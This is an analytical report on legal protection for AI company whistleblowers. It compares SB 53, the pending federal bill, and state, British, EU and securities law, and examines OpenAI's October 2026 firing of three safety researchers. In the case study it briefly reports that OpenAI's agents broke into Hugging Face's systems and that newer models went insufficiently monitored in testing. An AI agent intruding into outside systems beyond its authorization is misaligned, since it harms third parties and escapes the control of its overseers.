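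The critics are right about dangers that break no law, since a machine-learning engineer outside the safety team may notice one and have no clear right to report it. But "illusion" is too strong a word for the law as a whole, because every employee can report a violation of it. The remedies are also better than the critics suggest. According to the text on FindLaw, a court can order temporary relief while a case continues, and must consider the chilling effect on other covered employees when deciding whether to do so. The law also prohibits developers from adopting a contract that prevents a protected report, so a covered employee doesn't have to wait for a dispute to find out whether her confidentiality agreement applies.

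However, California can fine a company only up to $10,000 for violating SB 53's whistleblower protections, which is 0.002% of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as large. The maximum fine for other violations of SB 53 is $1 million. A lawsuit by the employee is a greater threat to the company than the whistleblower fine.

Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report these dangers and violations internally. The company must send monthly updates to the person who made the report. It must also share reports with its directors and officers at least once a quarter, except with those the report accuses.

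LawAI found a gap in this arrangement. An employee may use the anonymous channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but she is protected from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. Someone with an honest worry but little evidence can therefore follow the company's procedure correctly and still have no claim under that section if her manager identifies her and retaliates. Identifying her may not be difficult, since few people know about any given test and nothing explicitly forbids the company from looking for the source.

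### The proposals in Congress

No federal law specifically protects AI employees. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties, and Representative Jay Obernolte introduced a version in the House. The National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, supports the bill. Congress had not passed it by December 2026. If it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

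The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors. They could report a violation of federal law, a security weakness that might let someone steal an advanced AI system, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. They could report to regulators, law enforcement, members of Congress or people inside the company with authority over the problem.

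In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a set of suggested amendments to the bill, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) object to the phrase about a failure to respond appropriately. They argue that the whistleblower would have to show both a danger and an inadequate response, and that a company could cite any response, however cosmetic, as a defence. This somewhat overstates the burden, because the bill also protects reports of conduct that the employee reasonably believes to be a violation. She would not have to prove that the response was in fact inadequate.

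The phrase also causes a problem when a danger is first reported. If the tester is the first person to notice the nerve agent result, the company has not yet had a chance to respond, so it cannot have failed to. Read literally, the bill might not protect her when she first tells her manager, though a company should want that report. Congress could fix this by deleting the phrase, as Gitau and colleagues recommend, or by applying it only to reports made outside the company.

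Gitau and colleagues also want the bill to cover violations of state AI laws. Otherwise, a researcher who reports that her employer broke the framework it published under SB 53 would have federal protection only if the breach also violated federal law or left a serious danger unaddressed. California law would still protect her if she works in California.

An employee who wins would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and damages. Gitau and colleagues worry that courts would not count equity as pay. They cite self-reported figures in which the median engineer at Anthropic earns about $557,000 a year, 44–57% of it in equity. Even if a court doubled only the cash, that engineer would get between $479,000 and $624,000 for a year out of work, which is close to her full pay with equity. The larger loss is growth in the value of her unvested shares. If her $1 million grant has risen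 to $5 million and half is unvested, she loses $2.5 million when the company dismisses her. The bill should specify whether she can recover it.

Employees may also have less time to act than the bill's six-year limit suggests. Gitau and colleagues count that limit among the bill's strengths, but it applies to lawsuits. Before suing, an employee must complain to the Department of Labor under a procedure taken from an aviation safety law, and complaints under that law are due within 90 days. Unless Congress adds a longer period to the bill, an employee who spends four months looking for a lawyer could lose her claim.

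Employees on work visas also risk losing their right to stay in the country. Someone on an H-1B visa, which depends on an employer's sponsorship, usually has 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave. A court victory two years later may come too late. Gitau and colleagues suggest letting employees who can make a credible case of retaliation stay and work while their complaint is pending. This would help many AI researchers, although Congress would have to decide how to deal with people who file complaints mainly to extend their stay.

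Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, also tried to attach nearly identical protections to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The Congressional Record (2026) lists their amendment as submitted on 24 June and "ordered to lie on the table", which means senators could take it up later. Filing the amendment did not make it part of the bill, and the bill had not become law by the start of December.

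*The Great American AI Act* (2026), a discussion draft from Obernolte's office, contains its own whistleblower protections along with rules for AI developers. Large developers would have to publish safety frameworks and give licensed auditors access to their records, systems and staff. A company that knowingly misstated its compliance in a report on a new model could face a penalty of up to $1 million for each day of the violation. These duties would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

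According to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), the draft would also override California's, New York's and Illinois's frontier safety laws for three years, but would leave generally applicable state laws in place. If Congress passed both the draft and Grassley's bill, breaking a framework promise could violate federal law, and employees anywhere in the country could report it. But if the draft suspended SB 53 and the draft's own protections were weaker, covered employees in California could lose rights they now have. The draft was not law in December 2026.

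### New York, Illinois, Britain and the European Union

New York law already protects employees and contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. An employee must make a good-faith effort to tell her employer before going to a public body, except in cases such as imminent danger. Illinois has protected reports of similar dangers since 2025, although Sayidali and colleagues describe New York as the exception among the states.

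Both states have also passed frontier AI laws that take effect on 1 January 2027. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, says that SB 53 inspired them. Once large developers have to publish safety frameworks in these states, employees there should be able to report a breach of one as a violation of law. The states' general whistleblower laws would still protect employees who warn about dangers that break no law, and those laws don't have California's 50-person threshold.

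British law is older and in some ways broader. Since 1999 it has protected workers who reasonably believe that a disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show a crime, a breach of a legal obligation, or a danger to anyone's health or safety, among other things. The danger need not be illegal or threaten more than one person. The law applies to Google DeepMind's staff in London. A worker who loses her job for a protected disclosure can win compensation with no upper limit, and any contract term that would stop her from making one is void.

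The danger must be present or likely, however, and a British tribunal has read "likely" in this law as more probable than not. A 2% chance that a model helps someone start an epidemic might fail that test. A tribunal could instead accept that a company already puts people in danger by taking that risk, but a researcher cannot count on it. Britain also has no dedicated AI regulator, so she would have to find an official body whose remit covers the problem, such as the Health and Safety Executive, or go to a member of Parliament.

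Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's 2019 Whistleblower Directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. It covers employees, contractors, job applicants, shareholders and suppliers' workers, as well as a whistleblower's colleagues and relatives who might suffer retaliation. SB 53 does not cover relatives, which LawAI regrets because spouses in the San Francisco area often both work in AI.

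The directive mostly covers breaches of EU law rather than dangers as such. But the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so ignoring a serious danger can itself be a breach. A researcher would report that failure, using her evidence of the danger to support the claim. If the duties are broad, this is an effective way to cover dangers that would otherwise be lawful. It works less well for a danger that the company has assessed carefully and decided to accept.

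The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, opened an encrypted reporting tool that people can use anonymously in November 2025, about eight months before the directive protected people who report violations of the AI Act. An employee in San Francisco can send a report, but if her company then fires her, she probably cannot rely on the directive in an American court.

### When a developer sells shares to the public

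A listed company must make regular statements to investors, and its employees can report false ones. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* notes that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act may protect employees of listed companies who report securities fraud, shareholder fraud or violations of SEC rules to a federal agency, a member of Congress or a supervisor. Google and Meta employees have had this protection for years. Anthropic, which filed a prospectus in October 2026, comes under the act once its registration takes effect.

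Some protections apply whether or not a company is publicly listed. Private companies also sell shares and can defraud investors, and SEC Rule 21F-17, which bans obstructing whistleblowers, covers private companies too, so anonymous OpenAI employees could complain to the SEC about their contracts in 2024. The SEC also pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the money it collects when their information leads to penalties above $1 million. A listing mainly adds the Sarbanes-Oxley protection for internal reports and leads the company to make many more public statements that could be false or misleading.

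A researcher can therefore sometimes report a safety problem as a securities violation. If a company tells investors that it tests every model for dangerous abilities, and she knows that it skipped a test, she may have evidence of fraud. Frances Haugen took this approach in 2021, when her lawyers complained to the SEC that Facebook had misled investors about harms that its own research had found. The approach fails if the company made no relevant statement or warned investors about the danger. Anthropic's prospectus mentions the possibility of human extinction, so an employee's report that the company's technology might cause it would not show that investors had been misled.

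### Three disclosures compared

The laws differ most clearly when the same employee reports different things. The table covers three cases, in which she reports that her company has broken a promise in its published safety framework, built a model with a lawful but dangerous ability, or shelved a study that found its product was destroying jobs. In each case, she works where the law applies, has a reasonable belief and reports to an appropriate public authority.

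| Law | Status in December 2026 | Broken safety framework | Lawful but dangerous ability | Shelved study of job losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, including SB 53 | In force | Protected | Covered employees only, above the catastrophic threshold | Not protected |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Not passed | Only if it breaks federal law or leaves a serious danger unaddressed | Protected if the company fails to respond appropriately | Not protected |
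| New York and Illinois | General laws in force, frontier laws from January 2027 | Probably protected from January 2027 | Protected if substantial and specific | Not protected |
| European Union | In force for the AI Act since August 2026 | Protected if it also breaches the AI Act | Protected if the company neglected a duty under the Act | Not protected |
| Britain | In force | Only if it shows a legal breach or a danger | Protected if someone's health or safety is probably at risk | Not protected |
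| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | In force, listed companies | Only if the company misled investors | Only if the company misled investors | Only if the company misled investors |

The last column shows the least protection. Shelving a study is normally legal, and losing a job is not the kind of danger to health or safety that these laws cover. An economist could be protected indirectly if her company had lied to Congress about the results or misled its investors. Otherwise she has no more protection than someone who leaks a marketing plan, although the public may have a much greater interest in what she knows.

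Legislators could add suppressed research to the list of protected subjects, but suppression would be hard to define because companies often drop studies when the data are poor or the researcher has moved to another project. A narrower rule might protect an employee who tells a regulator that a company's public statement about jobs contradicts its own finished research. An official could check that claim by comparing the two documents. The rule would not protect an economist whose company shelved a study and said nothing publicly, so a right to publish would help that economist more than whistleblower law could.

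### Reports to evaluators and the press

No American law in the table names outside evaluators as people who may receive a protected report, though an evaluator may understand the tester's nerve agent result better than any official. Grassley's bill would protect a report to someone "working for the employer" who has authority to investigate, which might include an evaluator the company had hired for that purpose. Relying on this would be risky for an employee who reports to a nonprofit that tests models without payment. In Britain, an employee who follows a procedure authorised by her employer is protected as if she had told the employer, so a company could make an evaluator a safe recipient by naming it in that procedure.

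A related problem arises when an evaluator's employee discovers that a developer reported only the favourable half of a test. Gitau and colleagues point out that Grassley's bill would not protect her from the developer, because she is neither its employee nor its contractor. They suggest covering anyone with access to a non-public system under a written agreement. European law already comes closer to this, because it covers people who work for a company's contractors and suppliers.

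Going to the press is the riskiest choice in the United States. In 2011 a federal appeals court whose territory includes California ruled against two Boeing auditors who had told a Seattle newspaper about weaknesses in the company's financial controls. The court held that Sarbanes-Oxley protected reports to the authorities and to supervisors, but not leaks to the media. SB 53 and Grassley's bill do not list journalists as recipients either. An employee who took any of the three disclosures in the table to a newspaper first would therefore normally lose whistleblower protection for it.

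Government employees in the United States already have protection for going directly to the public, though Gitau and colleagues describe such protection as unprecedented in the country. The law under which Teresa Chambers won her case protects disclosures to the press unless a statute or a secrecy order forbids them. In 2015 the Supreme Court sided with Robert MacLean, an air marshal who had told a reporter that the government planned to remove marshals from some overnight flights. Congress has thus accepted that employees may properly take their concerns to a newspaper when public safety is at stake, but only if they work for the government.

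The European directive allows an employee to go public if she has reported to the authorities and they have not taken appropriate action within three months, or six in some cases. She can also go public at once if she reasonably believes that the public faces an imminent or manifest danger, or that officials are unlikely to deal with the problem because, for example, someone may destroy the evidence. Britain has somewhat similar conditions. Under these rules, the law could protect an employee who told a European newspaper about the framework breach or the neglected danger, but not one who told it about the study of job losses.

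Such rules come close to the fourth request in the Right to Warn letter and add a test for when other processes have failed. They also give officials a reason to answer warnings. If California adopted them, a developer could no longer assume that a warning would stay with a state office that lacked the power or the staff to act on it.

### False reports and leaked secrets

Companies reasonably fear that protection will encourage false accusations. An employee who expects to lose her job could report an invented danger and then claim that any dismissal was retaliation. Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider tested this concern with a laboratory experiment in *Whistleblower Protection* (2020). Participants played employers who could break the law, employees who could report them, and prosecutors who decided whether to investigate. Some employees were unproductive, so their employers had an ordinary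 reason to fire them.

When employees could easily get protection on the basis of a claimed belief, they made more true reports but also more false ones. Each report was then less likely to be true, so prosecutors had less reason to investigate and the law deterred employers less. Stricter protection, based more on the facts, reduced these problems.

An increase in true reports can lead to fewer discoveries. Let *q* be the share of reports that are true, *B* the value of confirming a true one and *C* the cost of an investigation. Investigating a typical report is worthwhile only if *qB* > *C*. Suppose *C* is a third of *B*, so that more than a third of reports must be true. An office that receives 20 true reports and 10 false ones under a strict rule will investigate. Under a lax rule, it receives 30 true reports and 90 false ones. Only a quarter are true, so the office stops investigating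 and confirms none of the true ones.

These numbers are invented, and the people in the experiment were playing for modest sums, not risking careers and friendships as researchers might. A frontier researcher with three job offers has little reason to invent a danger to keep her job, though the temptation would be greater during lay-offs. The experiment is a good argument for requiring a reasonable belief, with some factual basis, but a weaker argument for requiring proof. A tester who had to prove that a model was dangerous before she could safely mention it would usually stay quiet.

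Whistleblowers seem to have better motives than the objection assumes. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) uses a random sample from public lists of notable whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries, including energy and intelligence. At least 26 of the 30 whistleblowers appeared to have some moral motive. At least ten also had a grudge, but a grudge does not make a report false, and a person with no complaint against a company has less reason to take the risk of reporting it. Britain dropped its good-faith requirement for most purposes in 2013, and tribunals can now reduce compensation by up to 25% if a whistleblower did not act in good faith.

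Employers retaliated against at least 17 of the 30 whistleblowers, and three more cases were unclear. Whistleblowing damaged the careers of at least 13. Half of the 30 first reported the problem inside their organisation, but at least 25 eventually went to someone outside it. A law that protected only internal reports would therefore have stopped protecting many of them when they went outside. At least 12 had doubted that anyone would act on their report, and a ban on retaliation cannot remove that doubt.

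Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample has serious limits. It includes only people whose reports succeeded and became well known, so it provides little information about those who failed or stayed silent, and it may make retaliation by employers look more common than it is. Only four people in the sample sought anonymity, and two of them were later exposed, but anonymous whistleblowers are less likely to be well known enough to be included.

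Beri and Baker recommend a well-funded government office for AI whistleblowers that would accept anonymous reports, advise people before they come forward and pay rewards from the fines it collects. Grassley's bill offers no rewards. Beri and Baker argue that the number of false reports matters less than how many succeed, because a company has less reason to obey the law if it expects punishment either way. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year and rewarded 47 people. It had perhaps 30 to 50 staff to sort the tips. With 40 staff, each person would have sorted about two and a half tips every working day. An AI office would probably receive far fewer, but its staff would need to understand the technical claims.

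That answer only partly addresses the evidence from the experiment. Good staff can stop false reports from succeeding, but they still have to spend time on them, and it was this burden that discouraged the prosecutors. Funding and a reasonable-belief test address different parts of the problem, so a legislature that wants generous protection should pay for both investigators and advisers who can talk people out of weak reports. Europe also requires penalties for people who knowingly report false information. If used rarely, these penalties should deter made-up reports without frightening people who are merely unsure.

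Leaked secrets are a more serious worry at an AI company than at most others, since a competitor or a hostile government could use what a whistleblower reveals. But a whistleblower can report to a regulator without making secrets public. Since 2016, US federal law has given people immunity for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The draft Great American AI Act would allow only officials who specifically need incident reports to see them. Whistleblowing can also help protect secrets, for example when an employee tells Congress that her company's security is too weak to stop a foreign spy from stealing a model.

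Like the older whistleblower laws, the trade-secret immunity covers only reports of suspected illegality. The tester who reports a lawful danger could be protected from dismissal in New York and still be sued over the technical details she gave an official. Congress could close this gap by extending the immunity to confidential reports of a substantial and specific danger. LawAI also notes that SB 53 sets no confidentiality rules for reports to state officials, so whether the whistleblower's name and the company's secrets stay private depends on how careful those officials are.

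## Retaliation and the difficulty of proving it

A researcher can make a legally protected report and still lose a retaliation case. She has to prove four things: she raised a concern, the company knew about it, the company then dismissed, demoted or otherwise harmed her, and it did so because of the concern. Emails and a termination notice will usually establish the first three. The fourth depends on a manager's reasons for the decision, and the company holds most of the evidence about them.

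### Who has to prove what

At-will employment makes the cause of a dismissal harder to prove, because a company that needs no reason to dismiss someone often gives a vague one or none. A lawful explanation is nearly always available, such as a shrinking team, a poor last review, or a violation of a rule that many people break. Several of these explanations can be true even when the company also had an unlawful reason.

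Some laws make the employee prove that she would still have her job if she had said nothing. Lawyers call this but-for causation, and in 2013 the US Supreme Court applied it to retaliation claims under the main federal law against workplace discrimination. Whistleblower laws often use a "contributing factor" standard, which is easier for employees to meet. Sarbanes-Oxley, California's general whistleblower statute and SB 53 all use it, and Grassley's bill would too. The employee first has to prove that her report more likely than not played some part in the decision, even a minor one. The company then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same thing anyway. American judges who have put a number on "clear and convincing" tend to choose a probability of about 75%.

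Suppose the tester reports her nerve agent result. Two weeks later, the company discovers that she once sent a confidential file to her personal email and fires her. The jury is convinced that her report played some part in the firing, but also thinks there is a 60% chance that the company would have fired her over the file alone. She loses under but-for causation, because the report probably made no difference, but wins under the contributing-factor standard, because 60% is well short of the 75% the company would have to show.

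Courts can take many years to apply even the generous standard. Trevor Murray, an analyst at the bank UBS, told his manager that traders were pressing him to slant his research. UBS dismissed him in 2012 while it was cutting staff. A jury awarded him nearly $1 million, but an appeals court threw out the verdict because he had not proved that UBS meant to retaliate. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that he did not have to prove that. The appeals court threw out the verdict again in 2025, this time because the trial judge had told jurors to look for anything that "tended to" affect the decision to dismiss him.

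Europe's Whistleblower Directive makes retaliation easier for employees to prove. Once an employee shows that she made a protected report and suffered harm, the court presumes retaliation and the employer has to justify what it did. A dismissed employee has a harder case under British law, because the tribunal must find that her disclosure was the main reason for the dismissal.

Few managers write down that they are punishing a critic, so most cases depend on circumstantial evidence such as timing. Timing is weak evidence at an AI company, because raising concerns is part of a safety researcher's job. Suppose 80 of the 100 people on a safety team have raised a concern in the past three months. If the company dismisses three team members for unrelated reasons, there is about a 51% chance that all three had recently raised one. Since 2024, California has presumed retaliation in some cases when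 the punishment comes within 90 days of a protected complaint, though the employer can rebut this. If the team's concerns counted as protected complaints, the presumption could cover most of its members most of the time.

The company's treatment of other people who broke the same rule is more informative. If three colleagues also sent files home and got only a warning, the tester has a strong case. The case is also stronger if the company changes its explanation or skips its own disciplinary procedure.

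### The dismissals of October 2026

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI let two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records for six days. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, and Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation. Jasmine Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

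On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed all three researchers. An OpenAI spokesperson said that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026), and the company described a pattern of misconduct. According to *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), they were accused of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, which OpenAI did not name. Bloomberg reported that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure.

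A week later, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. They wrote that they had acted within the company's norms and that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak. They urged OpenAI to keep its promise of access for outside evaluators, preserve its ability to monitor how its models reason, and set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. They denied leaking information for a September article in The Information about OpenAI's Astra model, and said the article had damaged their work. They had also heard a rumour about somebody sharing a board-level memo, which OpenAI had never raised with them.

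OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that the three researchers had violated clear policies, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said they had done so more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. OpenAI gave NPR an internal memo in which a research leader strongly agreed with the researchers' recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

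The researchers' own accounts come from the letter and from posts on X that NPR and Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, quote. Each of them describes a different reason or a different set of facts:

| Researcher | Reason the researcher says OpenAI gave | The researcher's reply | Records that could help settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow the policies as they then stood | His messages, and the policy in force when he sent them |
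| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. She opened one sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes | IT requests and access logs |
| Balesni | He talked too much to outside safety organisations | He shared no intellectual property, removed sensitive details and kept his managers informed | The material he shared, and his exchanges with managers |

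Korbak says that OpenAI gave him its reason only in conversation, without telling him which messages were at fault, before a security guard took his badge and walked him out. In Britain, an employee with enough service can demand written reasons for a dismissal, and the employer must provide them within 14 days. Written reasons would make it harder for the company to change its explanation later, though they would not prove that it was being honest.

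Nobody disputes that OpenAI dismissed the three, or that Korbak dealt with METR as part of his job. The two sides disagree about whether the researchers broke any policy and whether the policies were clear. The researchers wrote that OpenAI was developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation "in real time", while OpenAI called its policies clear. Both could be right if the rules on confidential files were established and the rules on talking to evaluators were new. OpenAI has not disclosed which policies it meant, what information was involved, who received it, or whether other employees did the same things and kept their jobs.

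Soon after the first reports, and before the public knew what the three researchers had shared, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, wrote that OpenAI appeared to be firing whistleblowers. On 29 October he and 19 other House Democrats sent Sam Altman 11 sets of questions. They asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, why it justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. They wanted answers by 13 November and a promise not to fire people who share safety information.

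By then, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) had given a more specific account of the investigation. OpenAI had reportedly checked the three researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. People use disappearing messages to hide leaks, and also to protect sensitive conversations from hackers. If the messages are gone, it may be impossible for either side to show whether the researchers revealed secrets in them. In a lawsuit, missing evidence hurts whichever side has the burden of proof.

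Koch (2026), writing with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, treats the case as closed in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, arguing that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for doing so. All three are advocates who help AI whistleblowers speak out. They are right that OpenAI has provided no public evidence for its account. But a company can, without contradicting itself, invite an evaluator in and punish an employee who gives the evaluator, or someone else, material it never agreed to share. The argument works only if the employees had permission to share what they did, which is disputed.

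### The four elements in this case

It is unclear whether the three raised a concern that the law protects. Charlie Bullock, a policy director at LawAI, withheld judgement on the dismissals but noted that California law does not protect reports to private third parties, and Nolan quotes him as adding that it probably shouldn't. If he is right about the law, Korbak's account, even if entirely true, does not obviously describe illegal retaliation. Answering METR's questions was an assigned task, and answering them too freely is different from reporting a danger.

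A claim based on what the researchers said inside OpenAI might be stronger. Balesni had been discussing commitments to keep AI systems monitorable with board members and senior executives. If he warned them that a specific OpenAI project created a serious danger, California law might protect that warning regardless of what he later said to outsiders. No such warning by him is public. Constantin reports that, according to the House letter, two OpenAI employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The coverage of the letter does not connect those two employees with the three employees OpenAI dismissed.

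It would probably be easier to show that OpenAI knew the researchers' views, at least those they had expressed openly. Wang had coined "pacing", the term that staff at several companies adopted in their petition for slower development. But 394 OpenAI employees signed that petition, so agreeing with it cannot by itself explain why OpenAI dismissed these three. A court would also want to know who made the decision and what that person had heard. All three were clearly harmed, since they lost their jobs.

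The evidence on what caused the dismissals is mixed. They came about a month after METR published its report on the break-in, which was embarrassing for OpenAI, but also a month after the leak about Astra, when any company would have been looking for the source. OpenAI's statement that the mishandling "went beyond" work with an evaluator suggests that this work was part of its complaint. That fits what Korbak says he heard, but does not show whether OpenAI objected to his candour or to a real breach. Wang's case is the easiest to check, since her request to IT and her report to the executive should both have left timestamped records. If those records support her, a dismissal for one misdirected click would look harsh, and OpenAI would need to show what else she had done.

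Balesni invited OpenAI to write to the three researchers directly with any specific concerns, and predicted that it would not. Employers commonly stay silent to protect former staff's privacy and to avoid giving them material for a lawsuit, but privacy is no reason to withhold the details from the former staff themselves. The researchers' confidentiality agreements probably stop them from publishing the material that OpenAI objects to, even if it would clear them.

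### Two earlier cases at OpenAI

In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed two researchers over alleged leaks. Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on controlling future superhuman AI, and Pavel Izmailov worked on reasoning and had spent time on the safety team. Silicon UK noted that the dismissals followed an internal investigation. Woo and Palazzolo's *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* relied on one person with knowledge of the matter and could not establish what the two had leaked. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* speculated about which leak was involved but had no direct evidence. Internal politics is another possible reason, because Aschenbrenner was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, who had joined the failed attempt to remove Altman the previous November.

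Aschenbrenner gave his side two months later in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said he had shown three outside researchers a brainstorming document about safety after removing what he thought was sensitive. He had also sent board members a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies. By his account, OpenAI told him the memo was why it had fired him rather than only warning him. OpenAI has said the concerns he raised did not lead to his departure.

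If Aschenbrenner's account is accurate, the memo was a contributing factor in his dismissal, even if the document did breach confidentiality. He would still have had to show that the law protected the memo, and OpenAI could have tried to prove that it would have dismissed him over the document alone. The contributing-factor standard exists for cases like this, in which an employee broke a rule but had also given the company another reason to want them gone.

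In the other case, which involved no leak, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026 who had opposed its plan to allow erotica on ChatGPT. KFGO, a North Dakota radio station, summarised the Wall Street Journal's report the following month. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague because of his sex, an allegation she called "absolutely false". OpenAI also denied that her departure was related to issues she had raised.

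She could have been right about the product and still have treated a colleague unfairly, or the accusation could have been false and still have been OpenAI's real reason for dismissing her. A court could examine the complaint, its timing, and how OpenAI had handled similar complaints against people who supported the product, but none of that is public. Whistleblower laws also often do not cover internal opposition to a lawful product, so she might have had no retaliation claim even if OpenAI dismissed her for that opposition.

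In all three episodes, OpenAI denied punishing anyone for raising concerns. Outsiders could not check its explanation, which is a good reason to want an outside body to examine the records. But the episodes are weak evidence of a policy of retaliation, because OpenAI has thousands of employees and these are the dismissals that journalists chose to report.

### How unclear rules silence colleagues

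Even if OpenAI was right that each of the three broke a clear rule unrelated to criticism, their colleagues still have to guess which rules those were. They have heard that one person talked to METR in the wrong way, that another talked to outsiders too much, and that the company may have objected to disappearing messages. A cautious employee would avoid all of these, although OpenAI may not have objected to most of them.

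Small risks add up when a researcher talks to outsiders often. Suppose she wants to discuss ten matters with an evaluator, and OpenAI's policy would allow eight. She cannot tell which eight, and she thinks each conversation has a 5% chance of costing her job. If the risks are independent, having all ten conversations gives her a roughly 40% chance of being fired (1 − 0.95^10). She may well have none of them, in which case the company prevents two improper disclosures but loses eight useful conversations.

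The US Supreme Court has objected to vague government restrictions on speech because people who fear breaking them "steer far wider of the unlawful zone" than they need to. That doctrine does not bind private employers, but their employees have the same reason to be careful. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), Jonathon Penney found similar behaviour among Wikipedia readers, who had much less to lose than a researcher with unvested equity. After news of mass surveillance by the US government broke in June 2013, views of articles on terrorism-related subjects fell by 20% or more, although reading them was legal.

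The evidence of a chilling effect at OpenAI comes mostly from Korbak and colleagues, who have an interest in the matter and no longer work there. The effect is plausible, but nobody has published a measurement of it. OpenAI could run an anonymous survey, or count how often its staff contacted approved evaluators before and after the dismissals. The count would be hard to interpret if OpenAI had also cut the evaluators' access.

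OpenAI's promise not to dismiss people for raising concerns does little to remove the uncertainty, because employees cannot tell whether the company will treat a frank conversation with METR as raising a concern or as mishandling information. It would help more if the company published the rule and described the kind of conduct that broke it, leaving out names and secrets. It could also let staff ask in advance and give them a dated written answer that protects them if they follow it. Precise rules let people go right up to the limit. A company might object to that, but it should mostly want it when staff are talking to an evaluator it invited.

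### What happens to whistleblowers

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, examines 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed about 17% of the cases, more than the SEC or the companies' auditors did. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said they were fired, resigned under pressure or had their duties changed significantly because they exposed the fraud. Many had to move to a different industry, and often a different town.

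That figure is very high, but it is based on the allegations of a few dozen people at most. Like Beri and Baker's 30 cases, it also covers only wrongdoing that became public, so it would leave out an employee whose manager thanked her and fixed the problem.

Surveys of ordinary employees find much less retaliation. *Whistleblowing in the Australian Public Sector* (2008), a study of 118 government agencies led by A. J. Brown, found that 22% of people who had reported wrongdoing said managers or colleagues had treated them badly for it. In a 2010 survey by the US Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears civil servants' employment cases, about a third of those who thought they had been identified as the source of a report said they had faced reprisals or threats. Government workers are harder to dismiss than most company researchers, so retaliation may be more common at AI companies. Both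 surveys also rely on employees' own judgements, and some employees may have blamed a report for treatment that had another cause.

A hypothetical example shows how far selection could explain the difference. Of 1,000 employees who report a problem, 900 have their reports dealt with quietly, and their companies retaliate against 5% of them. The other 100 reports become public scandals, and the companies retaliate against 80% of those employees. The overall rate is 12.5%, but someone who studies only the scandals will find 80%. Retaliation also helps create scandals, because an employee who has already lost her job has less reason to keep quiet.

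Selection can hide retaliation as well. Someone who loses her job and signs a non-disparagement agreement in return for severance pay will not appear in a list of known cases, and neither will someone whose manager stops inviting her to meetings. In a later paper, *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales estimated that only about a third of corporate frauds are detected. They based the estimate on the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, after which new auditors and others scrutinized its former clients unusually closely. Employees presumably knew about some of the undetected frauds and either said nothing or spoke up without effect.

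People who bring a legal claim rarely win a ruling. Richard Moberly examined the first three years of decisions under Sarbanes-Oxley in *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007). Employees won 3.6% of the cases that government investigators decided and 6.5% of those that went on to an administrative judge. These figures exclude settlements, which may include many of the stronger claims, and some of the losing claims were surely bad. But Moberly found that officials often read the law too narrowly and misapplied the burden of proof. Many employees lost because officials decided that the law did not cover them or their report, so nobody ruled on why the company had punished them.

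## Internal channels for raising concerns

Most employees who notice a danger tell someone at the company, usually their manager, long before they consider legal action. This works well when the manager agrees. An internal concerns channel is a company procedure for reporting a problem to someone other than one's manager, so it matters most when the manager disagrees or caused the problem.

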